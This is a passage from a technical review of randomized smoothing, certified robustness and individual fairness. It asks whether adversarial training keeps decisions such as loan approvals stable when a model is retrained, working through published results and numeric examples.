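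For a linear base classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The applicant in the previous section, with a score of 1 and feature weights of 2 and −1, is about 0.45 from the boundary. At σ = 0.5, the model approves about 81% of her noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.45. Smoothing a two-class linear model doesn't change her decision or anyone else's, because more than half of a person's noisy copies always fall on the same side of a flat boundary as the original.

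A bank that uses logistic regression therefore cannot make its decisions less dependent on the training data by smoothing the inputs at prediction time, because each retrained model would decide every case exactly as it would without smoothing. Prediction-time smoothing can affect training stability, if at all, only for models with curved or broken decision boundaries.

### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling, and their certification procedure has four steps.

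1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the class that f returns most often as the candidate.
2. Draw a new and larger set of n noisy copies, and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count. The method must have at most a probability α, usually 0.001, of producing a bound that is too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

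The second step needs new draws because a class that leads the first set by luck also has an inflated share in that set. The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. If f approves 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.87. The certified radius at σ = 0.5 is then 0.56, compared with 0.64 if the bank knew the true share was 90%.

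The number of draws also caps the radius. Suppose f approves all n copies. If the true approval probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 1,000 draws the bound is about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The cap applies even if f approves everyone, in which case no change to the record could alter the decision.

| Unanimous draws | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 |
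|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The cap matters for records with categorical features. With one-hot encoding, changing "renter" to "owner" moves a record a distance of about 1.41. At σ = 0.5, a bank that takes 1,000 draws cannot certify that a decision would stay the same after this change, however little housing status affects the model's output.

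Taking many draws from a large network requires a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 draws each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A typical credit model is much smaller and would need far less computation. A bank could also save draws by stopping early on clear cases and continuing on close ones. Confidence sequences would allow this because they are bounds that stay valid however long the sampling goes on. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes them and shows that Clopper–Pearson bounds are wider than necessary.

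### Randomness at prediction time

A bank that wants only a decision, without a certified radius, needs fewer draws. The simplest rule is to take 1,000 noisy copies and follow the majority. Suppose f refuses 51% of an applicant's noisy copies and approves 49%, so the smoothed classifier's true answer is "deny". The number of refusals averages 510, with a standard deviation of about 16. Approvals therefore outnumber refusals in about one run in four, so this applicant too could gain by applying repeatedly.

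*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using an attacker who resubmits the same image until the majority vote gets it wrong once. The smoothed classifier's accuracy against this attacker fell as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 draws.

Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure reduces the problem by abstaining. It returns the leading class only if a lead that large over the runner-up would be very unlikely if the two classes were equally likely. With two classes, 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 553 votes. The applicant with a 51% refusal share then gets no answer in more than 99% of runs, and the wrong answer in fewer than one run in 10,000. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4%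 with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most abstentions at 100 draws were on images that the smoothed classifier would have misclassified.

After an abstention, the bank still has to decide what to do with the applicant. It could take more draws, since 100,000 would produce an answer in nearly every run, or it could pass her file to a loan officer. If it treats an abstention as a refusal, chance still decides the outcome for some applicants, but around a different approval share. An applicant with a true approval share of 55.3% would be approved in about half of all runs and refused in the rest because the procedure abstained.

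The certificate does not prevent abstentions. A small change to a record can leave the smoothed class the same but bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such changes to force abstentions.

Another remedy is to reset the random seed before each prediction, as Lucas and colleagues did, so that an identical input always gets the same noise and the same answer. Against PGD, the fixed-noise and fresh-noise versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five draws. They concluded that the robustness comes from averaging over nearby inputs, not from the randomness itself.

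However, the applicant's answer still depends on the seed. If 51% of noisy copies of her application lead to refusal and the decision follows a simple majority of 1,000 draws, about one seed in four would lead to approval. She cannot discover this by applying again. Combining fixed noise with abstention is safer, because very few seeds would then lead to the wrong class.

A bank might also use one set of noise draws for all its applicants. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) does this for images, drawing noise 100,000 times for one image and reusing it for the others, which makes sampling time negligible. Reusing the draws doesn't change the probability that any one person's certificate is wrong, but the errors are no longer independent, so an unlucky set of draws could lead to wrong certificates for many people at once.

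A bank could avoid sampling if the noise can take only a few values. A computer can then try every combination and calculate the vote exactly, which is called de-randomized smoothing. For example, six yes-or-no fields have only 64 combinations. The Gaussian formula would not apply to such noise, so the bank would need a different certificate.

### Training with noise and smoothing at prediction time

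Randomized smoothing has two separable parts: noise training, which adds Gaussian noise to the base classifier's training inputs, and a vote over noisy copies of the input at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues use both, with the same σ in each. Their theorem requires only the vote, but a network trained without noise usually classifies noisy inputs badly, so its vote is wrong or too close to certify much.

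Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was zero for more than three quarters of the classes. Cohen and colleagues trained their network with noise at that level, and after smoothing it classified 66% of all test images correctly. They also varied the training noise while holding the prediction noise fixed. Any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise did more harm than too much.

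The two parts could affect training stability in different ways. Noise training changes the learning rule, so it may change how much two models differ when they are trained on different samples or with different seeds. The vote changes only how the bank uses the trained model to make a decision. A study that trains a network with noise but uses its ordinary predictions therefore tests only noise training and offers no certificate, while a study that smooths an ordinarily trained model tests only the vote.

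### Noise level, accuracy and radius

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy. More noise raises the largest radius the method can certify, but it also hides useful information and makes the classifier less accurate, for some classes much more than others.

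*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a method that removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then passes the cleaned image to a large pretrained classifier. The table compares the paper's CIFAR-10 figures with those of Cohen and colleagues from 2019.

| Source | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
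| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The zeros at σ = 0.25 come from the sampling cap and do not show that every prediction changes at those distances. At that noise level, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.95 with Cohen and colleagues' 100,000 draws and about 0.80 with Sun and colleagues' 10,000. The gains since 2019 are clear at low noise but absent at σ = 1.0, perhaps partly because of the smaller number of draws and a classifier not tuned for the task. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 64.4% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 52.4% at radius 1.0.

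Sun and colleagues propose choosing the noise level σ separately for each input. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and the final radius is the smaller of two certified radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this method reaches 70.5% clean accuracy and certifies 6.7% of images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.25 or 0.5 certifies none. But at radius 0.5 it certifies 45.3%, well below the 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. The method suits someone who needs a range of radii, but a bank that needs only one small radius would do better with a small fixed σ.

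Certificates in other norms are not comparable with these. The ℓ₁ norm, for example, adds up the changes to all features. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The new method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, so its figures depend on how accurate that approximation is.

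Fewer results exist for records than for images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to records of computer-network traffic at σ = 0.25 and reports certified accuracy between 59% and 82%. In the same tests, 91% to 100% of the correctly classified records stayed correctly classified under an actual attack. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious bound from only 200 draws. The attack may also have been weak, since it was designed against a different model. None of the records describe people, so these figures cannot show how much accuracy a lender would lose.

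### Deterministic certified training

Other methods certify a network without noise or voting. Many start from the range of values each feature can take within the radius and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. For the linear model above, letting both of the applicant's features vary by 0.3 gives scores between 0.1 and 1.9. These are all positive, so the model approves her everywhere within that radius. Certified training adjusts the weights so that even the worst output in the range gives the correct class.

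A network certified this way always gives the same record the same answer, with no sampling error and no seed to choose. However, the calculated ranges usually become wider than the true ones as they pass through the layers. Sun and colleagues note that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models. Training against these wide ranges can also severely restrict a network. When Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same small network, smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the deterministic method's training, which had driven many of the network's weights to zero. Size is less of an obstacle for credit models, so a lender might reasonably prefer a deterministic certificate.

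### What a certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to g's vote, so a bank that certifies g but then uses f's single answer has no guarantee. The certificate covers changes in only one norm, here straight-line distance, measured on the scale the bank chose for its features. *Position* (2025), a critique of security claims based on certification, makes clear that the guarantee concerns changes added to the input. A bank can certify a mistaken refusal as easily as a justified one.

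At α = 0.001, the procedure may wrongly certify up to about ten of every 10,000 applicants on average. Rounding can cause further errors, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* solves this problem by drawing noise from whole numbers, so that the rounding errors can be bounded, and finds almost the same certified radii in practice.

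The most important limit for training stability is that the certificate covers one fixed base classifier and lapses when the bank retrains f. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, worked out what a bank would need to know to carry a certificate over. Let ζ be an upper bound on how often the old and new models disagree about noisy copies of a person's record. The new model's probability of returning the old top class is then at least p_A − ζ. If that exceeds one half, the new smoothed classifier gives the same decision within a radius of

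σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

For the applicant with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a disagreement of 1% reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61, and 8% reduces it to 0.46. At 40% or more, no guarantee remains. Ugare and colleagues tested networks after minor edits, such as storing the weights at lower precision or removing the smallest ones, and their average bounds on disagreement were 1% or less. They did not test networks retrained on different data or from another seed, which can differ much more.

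The formula shows how smoothing could protect a decision from retraining, since a large majority in the vote can outweigh some disagreement between the old and new models. But the bank can measure ζ only after it has trained the new model, and by then it can compare the two decisions directly. An advance guarantee would need a limit on how much retraining can change the model. Smoothing over the input does not provide that limit, though smoothing over the training data aims to.

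## The case that robustness makes individual decisions more stable

The argument that robust training also keeps decisions from changing when a model is retrained depends on margins, the gaps between people's scores and the approval threshold. If a person's margin is large enough that small changes to their record would not reverse the decision, a small change in the model should not reverse it either.

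For a linear model, changing the weights has the same effect on a person's score as some change to their record. The bank's model, with weights of 2 and −1, gives an applicant with record (1, 1) a score of 1. If retraining changes the weights to 1.8 and −1.1, her score falls to 0.7. The old model would have given the same score to the record (0.9, 1.1), so retraining has the same effect on her score as changing each feature by 0.1. The bank's decision to approve her withstands changes of up to one third in each feature, so she is still approved.

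Another applicant, with record (0.6, 1), had a score of 0.2 and a flip radius of 0.067. Retraining lowered her score by 0.22, which is equivalent to a change of 0.073 in each feature, so the bank now refuses her. If robust training had raised her flip radius to 0.1, and the effect of retraining had still been equivalent to a change of at most 0.073 in each feature, she would have kept her loan. The case would be even stronger if separately trained robust networks resemble one another, as some researchers claim.

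Two bodies of work support this position. One treats robustness as a form of individual fairness, and the other tests whether predictions that are stable under small changes to a person's record also stay the same when the model is retrained.

### Individual fairness as a limit on change

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness in 2012 as a limit on how differently a model may treat two people. In the version that Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, use, a model h is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and x′,

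distance between h(x) and h(x′) ≤ D(x, x′),

where the metric D measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz condition. Input stability is a close relative, since it also limits how the output responds to a change in the input, but it only requires the class to stay the same within some radius of one record.

A plain approve-or-deny rule can't satisfy the condition if features vary continuously. Two different decisions are a distance of 1 apart, so any two people on opposite sides of the decision boundary would have to differ by at least 1. But some such pairs are almost identical. The output therefore has to be graded, like a probability of approval.

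Someone must also choose the metric D, and that choice is often controversial. Yeom and Fredrikson propose instead finding the tightest metric under which a model is already fair and letting people judge whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear score with weights of 2 and −1, this metric is twice the difference in the first feature plus the difference in the second. If a hiring model is fair under a metric that assigns zero distance to applicants who differ only in race, the model doesn't use race directly.

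### A smoothing guarantee for every pair of people

Neural networks rarely have such a simple metric, so Yeom and Fredrikson use randomized smoothing to impose one. For Gaussian noise, the metric is a weighted straight-line distance:

D(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

The weight wᵢ sets how much a difference in feature i counts. The smoothed model adds noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) to feature i. A feature that should hardly matter has a small weight, so it receives a lot of noise. The model returns the share of noisy copies assigned to each class, whereas Cohen and colleagues' version returns the most common class.

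With two classes, the approval shares of any two people then differ by at most D(x, x′), whatever the base classifier. As in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the worst case is a flat boundary. The approval share then changes fastest for a person exactly on the boundary, at a rate of 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance. The chosen variance makes that rate √wᵢ, which is exactly the metric's limit. A second version uses Laplace noise and covers more than two classes and other norms, but more of its copies are very unlike the original record, and it loses more accuracy in practice.

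If every feature has noise with σ = 0.5, the approval shares of two applicants whose records are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 8 percentage points. This limit is the same for everyone, but Cohen and colleagues' certified radius depends on the applicant's approval share. The radius is 0.64 for an applicant with a 90% share but only about 0.013 for one with 51%, who gets almost no protection.

However, the uniform guarantee covers approval shares, which the bank has to turn into decisions. An applicant with a share of 51% may have a near neighbour with 43%, which is within the limit, but a bank that approves everyone above 50% would approve the first and refuse the second. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that picking the class with the largest share is incompatible with the fairness of the smoothed model. The bank could keep the guarantee by using the share to set a graded outcome, such as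 an interest rate, or by approving each applicant at random with a probability equal to her share. With random approval, though, her outcome would again depend on a random draw at prediction time.

Yeom and Fredrikson tested small neural networks that predicted income in Adult, reoffending in COMPAS, the Chicago police's scores for people's risk of involvement in a shooting, and seizures in recordings of brain activity. They took the metric's weights from a logistic regression on the same data. Networks smoothed with Gaussian noise roughly matched or beat the logistic regression. But the unsmoothed network was much more accurate than the logistic regression only on the seizure data, at 96.6% against 82.2%. On the other three datasets the two were within 1.5 points of each other, so a lender with similar data might do as well with a linear model, and could read the metric directly from its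 weights.

### Training along sensitive directions

Individual fairness can also guide training. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that enforcing the limit for every pair of people is generally intractable. Most methods therefore train on an approximation. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) adapts adversarial training for this purpose. Its method, SenSR, is modeled on experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names. SenSR searches for comparable records on which the classifier does badly and trains on them.

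The search resembles PGD, but where PGD allows any change within ε, SenSR charges for movement. For a record xᵢ with true class y, it looks for the record x that maximizes

loss(x, y) − λ · d(x, xᵢ)²,

where d ignores chosen sensitive directions, such as gender and race. Movement along those directions costs nothing, while a change in, say, education is expensive. The algorithm adjusts the price λ so that the average cost over the training records stays within a budget.

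On the Adult dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues made two copies of each record that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife. An ordinary network gave the two copies different predictions for about 15% of people. SenSR reduced this to under 7%, although the difference between husband and wife was not among its sensitive directions. For copies that differed in gender and race, SenSR reduced the share from 13.5% to 1.6%. It also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, from 82.9% to 78.9%. Removing the sensitive directions from the data instead gave a balanced accuracy of 82.7% and made predictions fully consistent across gender and race, but 13% of people got a different prediction as a husband than as a wife.

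A second experiment shows how much the choice of directions matters. A network that classified words as positive or negative also scored personal names, and its average score was 7.01 higher for typically Caucasian names than for typically African-American ones. Ordinary robust training, which guards against changes in all directions alike, reduced the gap to 3.88. SenSR, which learned its directions from a list of baby names, reduced it to 0.30, and accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%.

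SenSR's guarantee applies to the average loss after the worst movement within the budget, so it doesn't guarantee that the model treats any particular person fairly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) connects this family of methods to causal models, which compare a person with a counterfactual "twin" whose sensitive attribute is different.

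### Certified fair representations

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that gives each person a guarantee about the decision itself, based on an explicit rule for who counts as similar. Under one such rule, two people are similar if they match in every categorical feature except race and differ by at most a set amount in every numerical feature.

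A data producer then trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a new list of numbers and places similar people close together. A data consumer, such as the bank, trains a classifier on these numbers with PGD-style adversarial training. To certify a decision, the producer computes the most that any one feature of the encoding can differ between the applicant and anyone similar to her. The bank then proves that its classifier gives the same answer for every encoding whose features all lie within that distance of hers. Both calculations are exact for the small networks in the study, so the certificate involves no sampling and no threshold problem.

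Ruoss and colleagues compared networks trained with the method to the same networks trained without the fairness term. The table gives results for a rule that combines categorical and numerical differences.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
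| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Many more people receive certificates, and most of the accuracy losses are modest, but accuracy falls six points on German Credit, the only lending dataset. The share of people certified on Law School is low because the fairness term was set weakly. A person without a certificate may still be treated the same as everyone similar to her, because the bank usually checks a larger region than similar people occupy.

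Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, extended the approach to images, using smoothing to certify decisions because exact calculation is too slow. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, object that certificates like Ruoss and colleagues' cover only inputs near particular records. Their method starts from a network that is provably fair, for instance because it gives everyone the same output, and updates it in a way that preserves fairness for every possible input. But they require only that changing the sensitive attributes alone never alters the prediction. A model that never receives those attributes automatically meets this requirement, even if it relies on other features that stand in for them.

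### Fair models that disagree

All these guarantees concern how one trained model treats different people, so they don't ensure training stability, which depends on how different trained models treat the same person. Suppose the bank's smoothed model gives two similar applicants approval shares of 90% and 88%, and after retraining the shares are 12% and 10%. Each model treats the two applicants alike and can satisfy Yeom and Fredrikson's limit, but retraining has changed both decisions from approval to rejection. The majority rule described earlier is an extreme case, since every model it produces is fair under any metric.

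Ruoss and colleagues' division of labour between the producer and the bank helps a little. If the bank retrains only its classifier and keeps the encoder, the distances the producer computed remain valid, and the bank can then certify the new classifier. But certification shows only that the new classifier gives similar people the same answer, which may differ from the one they got before.

Yurochkin and colleagues trained networks on ten random splits of the Adult dataset. They could have measured training stability by checking how often the ten networks agreed about each person, but they published averages over the ten, which don't show that agreement. Individual fairness therefore provides a moral reason for robustness but no evidence that robust decisions stay the same after retraining.

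### Local stability and retrained language models

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*. They studied large language models, which are networks first trained on vast amounts of text. The models receive each table row as sentences such as "The age is 51." Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, adapts such a model to a task like credit scoring with only a few hundred labelled examples. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed can change individual predictions while accuracy stays about the same.

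Hamman and colleagues wanted to identify the people at risk without retraining. Let f(x) be the probability that one fine-tuned model gives to its predicted class for a person. They draw k random points x₁, …, x_k close to her record, in the space of numbers into which the language model converts text, and compute

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

The first term is the model's average confidence around the record, and the second is a penalty for predictions that vary there. Suppose two applicants both have f(x) = 0.9, so confidence alone would not distinguish them. If four points near one of them score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, her stability is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. If the points near the other score 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, his is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. In tests on artificial data, fine-tuned language models had irregular patches like the one around the second applicant in regions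 where they were confident.

To check the score, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models with different seeds for each of six datasets and three training sizes. They used two pretrained models, T0 and FLAN-T5. With T0, between 6% and 29% of test cases received conflicting predictions from at least two models of similar accuracy. They computed S from a single model, with k = 30, and compared it with the model's confidence, f(x), and with a method that uses dropout to imitate retrained versions of the model.

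The table gives the absolute rank correlation between each measure and how often pairs of T0 models disagreed about a case. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ordered the cases exactly by how often the models disagreed.

| Dataset | Training examples | Confidence | Dropout | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 128 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 128 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bank marketing | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
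| Heart disease | 128 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| German Credit | 64 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| German Credit | 128 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| German Credit | 512 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Car evaluation | 64 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Car evaluation | 128 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Car evaluation | 512 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

Local stability was usually the best predictor, often by a wide margin. But on German Credit, which matters here because it is the lending dataset, local stability was never the best predictor of disagreement among T0 models. Dropout did better at 512 examples. Local stability did predict how much the probabilities varied there (0.87 at 512 examples), but an applicant cares more about whether the decision changes. With FLAN-T5, local stability did at least as well as both alternatives on German Credit at every training size.

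Some of the published disagreement figures are also inconsistent. For T0 on Diabetes with 128 examples, 13% of people reportedly received conflicting predictions from some pair of models, but one model alone differed from the reference model for 17%. Under the paper's definitions, the first figure cannot be lower than the second, so the exact values deserve some caution.

The local stability score's practical advantage is that it is faster to compute. On Adult, training 100 models took 456 minutes and running them on the test set took another 95. Local stability needed only one model, which took under five minutes to train and 19 minutes to evaluate. In a larger test on about 100,000 hospital stays, 20% of predictions were confident but had low local stability. Hamman and colleagues didn't retrain models in that test, so we don't know how many of those predictions would have changed. Where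 several models are available, the ensemble-based consistency score in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) tracks disagreement more closely.

### The assumption about retraining

Hamman and colleagues also give a theorem that explains why stability around a record might carry over to other models. Let f̄(x) be the average probability that fine-tuned models give to the class for this person. For a tolerance γ, the theorem states that

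Pr[ f̄(x) ≥ S(x) − γ ] ≥ 1 − exp(−kγ²/32).

The theorem's bound holds only if γ exceeds roughly 2(α + tσ), plus a term for the curvature of the models. Here σ is the radius of the neighbourhood around the record, and α and t limit how far retraining may move a model. On average across that neighbourhood, every fine-tuned model's predictions must stay within α of the average model's, and the steepness with which they change must stay within t. The theorem therefore assumes that retraining has only a limited effect near this person, which is much of what the bank wants to know. The number α has a similar role to ζ, the limit on disagreement in Ugare and colleagues' formula for carrying over a smoothing certificate. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't directly computable, and that large changes in the training data would probably make it uninformative.

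Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak at the sample size in the experiments. With k = 30 and γ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is only about 21%. To reach 95% with γ = 0.3, the bank would need about 1,070 points near each applicant.

The theorem also concerns the average model, but the bank will use a single one. Suppose 60% of retrained models give an applicant a 0.9 probability of approval and the other 40% give her 0.3. The average is 0.66, above one half, but 40% of the models would refuse her. The evidence that local stability predicts actual disagreement therefore comes from the correlations, not the theorem.

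### Ranking people and reducing disagreement

The correlations show which people's predictions are most likely to change when models within one family are retrained, but not that a different training method would reduce the number of people affected. A rank correlation would stay the same if every person's rate of disagreement doubled.

Suppose four applicants have margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and retraining can move any score by up to 0.3. Only the first applicant's decision could change. The bank then adopts a robust method that doubles every margin, to 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0, but also makes the model more sensitive to its training data, so that retraining can move scores by up to 0.9. Now two applicants' decisions could change. They are still the two with the smallest margins, but more decisions depend on the training run than before, even though every margin is larger.

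*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) treats agreement among models and stability around a record as separate quantities. It proposes that a system consider both, across all comparable models, before declining to decide a case.

Hamman and colleagues present their score as a way to measure disagreement, not reduce it. They fine-tuned their 40 models by standard methods, without adversarial training, and varied the seed but not the people in the training data. Their results make the margin argument plausible, because cases with high confidence and little variation nearby tended to keep their predictions. Robust training makes decisions more stable overall only if it increases people's margins by a larger factor than it increases how much their scores move under retraining. To test this, researchers have to retrain both ordinary and robust models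 many times and count how many decisions change.

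## The case that adversarial training makes individual decisions more arbitrary

Black and Fredrikson retrained ordinary and robust networks many times and found that adversarial training usually increased the number of decisions that changed. Their study is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can make the decision about a person depend more on who else was in the training data, even as it protects that decision from small changes to the person's own record.

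### The leave-one-out experiment

The study used five datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, Adult contains census records with incomes, and Seizure contains brain recordings from 500 people. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, and Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,000 photographs of 1,680 people. The face network predicted whether two photographs showed the same person, as police software does when it compares a suspect's photograph with a database.

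On each dataset, Black and Fredrikson trained a baseline network and then retrained it 100 times, each time without one randomly chosen training example. For the face dataset, they retrained only 50 times because of the computation required. They used the same starting weights and seed for every run on a dataset and made the graphics processor's arithmetic repeatable. They calculated the expected leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) as the share of people whom at least one retrained network classified differently from the baseline.

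These shares are lower limits, because LUF is a maximum over every training example and trying more removals could only have added to the number of affected people. The 100 removals covered about an eighth of the training set on German Credit but less than 1% on Adult.

### Ordinary networks and linear models

With ordinary training, about 7% of people were affected on German Credit, 10% on Adult and 4% on Seizure. The rate was within a point of German Credit's on Fashion-MNIST and about 77% on the faces. In one case, the network matched two people as the same person with a score of 0.84, but the score was 0.07 when the network was trained without one photograph of a third person.

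Part of the 77% arose because the software drew new random pairs of faces during each training run. Black and Fredrikson repeated the experiment with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals, and about 69% of predictions still changed. The network trained on fixed pairs was less accurate, at 76% compared with 87%.

Removing the 39-year-old man from Adult changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset, including the one for the self-employed woman. If each of the 100 removals had changed predictions for a different random 2% of people, about 87% would have been affected. Only 10% were, which suggests that many of the same people's predictions change whoever is removed.

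High confidence did not reliably protect people. On most of the datasets, the baseline network had been more than 90% confident about a substantial share of those affected, which weakens the margin argument for networks like these. On Adult, however, LUF fell sharply as confidence rose.

Black and Fredrikson also ran the experiment with linear models. Far fewer people were affected, except on the faces dataset, where the linear model was only 58% accurate. On every dataset but Fashion-MNIST, all the affected people had scores within ten percentage points of the threshold. On the two datasets closest to lending, the linear models were nearly as accurate as the networks, with 74.5% against 75.0% on German Credit and 84.0% against 84.2% on Adult. A lender with similar data could therefore make its decisions much less dependent on individual training examples, with almost no loss of accuracy,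 by using a linear model instead of a network.

### What adversarial training changed

Black and Fredrikson then trained networks with PGD and TRADES on every dataset except the faces, for which researchers had not agreed on a form of attack. The table shows the share of people affected and each network's accuracy on new, unaltered data.

| Dataset | LUF, ordinary | LUF, PGD | LUF, TRADES | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, TRADES |
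|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | about 7% | nearly triple | nearly triple | 75.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Adult | about 10% | about 25% | about double | 84.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Seizure | about 4% | no increase | about double | 97.4% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 7% | about double | about double | 91.1% | 78.8% | 90.2% |

A bank that compared only accuracy would miss the change on German Credit. The three networks' accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, or two people in a test set of 200, but adversarial training raised the share of affected people to about one in five.

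The Adult result is more surprising. It shows that individual predictions can be unstable even when a model has a small gap between training and test accuracy, which people usually take as a sign that the model does not depend too closely on its training examples. The PGD network was about equally accurate on its training data and on new data, but removing a single example could change its prediction for about a quarter of the people. The ordinary network had a larger gap, 3.4 points, but a much lower LUF.

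Randomized smoothing had little effect. Black and Fredrikson applied it at prediction time to ordinarily trained networks, so they did not test training with noise. They used noise levels σ of about 0.22 to 0.32 and between 1,000 and 10,000 draws. On most datasets the share of affected people changed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary network's, except on Fashion-MNIST, where it fell from 91.1% to 86.8%. They suggest that averaging over nearby records cannot undo a larger shift of the boundary but probably does not add to it.

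The paper's summaries are stronger than its detailed results, which are the better guide because they describe the measurements directly. The introduction mentions an increase of "up to a factor of five", but the detailed results show a doubling on most datasets and a near tripling on German Credit. According to the abstract, adversarial training and smoothing have "opposite effects", and according to the conclusion, smoothing often reduces LUF mildly, but the detailed results show almost no effect from smoothing.

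### How one example could gain influence

Before the LUF study, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) proposed a reason why robust training might make a model more sensitive to its training data, in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. Robust training aims to keep predictions constant around any input, but it can enforce this only around the training examples, so each example fixes the model's output over a region instead of at one point.

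Suppose a bank judges loan applicants on one standardized feature, and all its past customers with a value above 1 repaid their loans except one man at 2.0. A flexible model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 would refuse everyone between 1.9 and 2.1 because of him. If it were trained to withstand changes of up to 0.5, it would refuse everyone between 1.5 and 2.5. Without him in the training data, the bank would approve all of these people, so raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the range of values where he determines the decision five times as wide. With three features and the same limit on each, the same increase would make the region 125 times as large.

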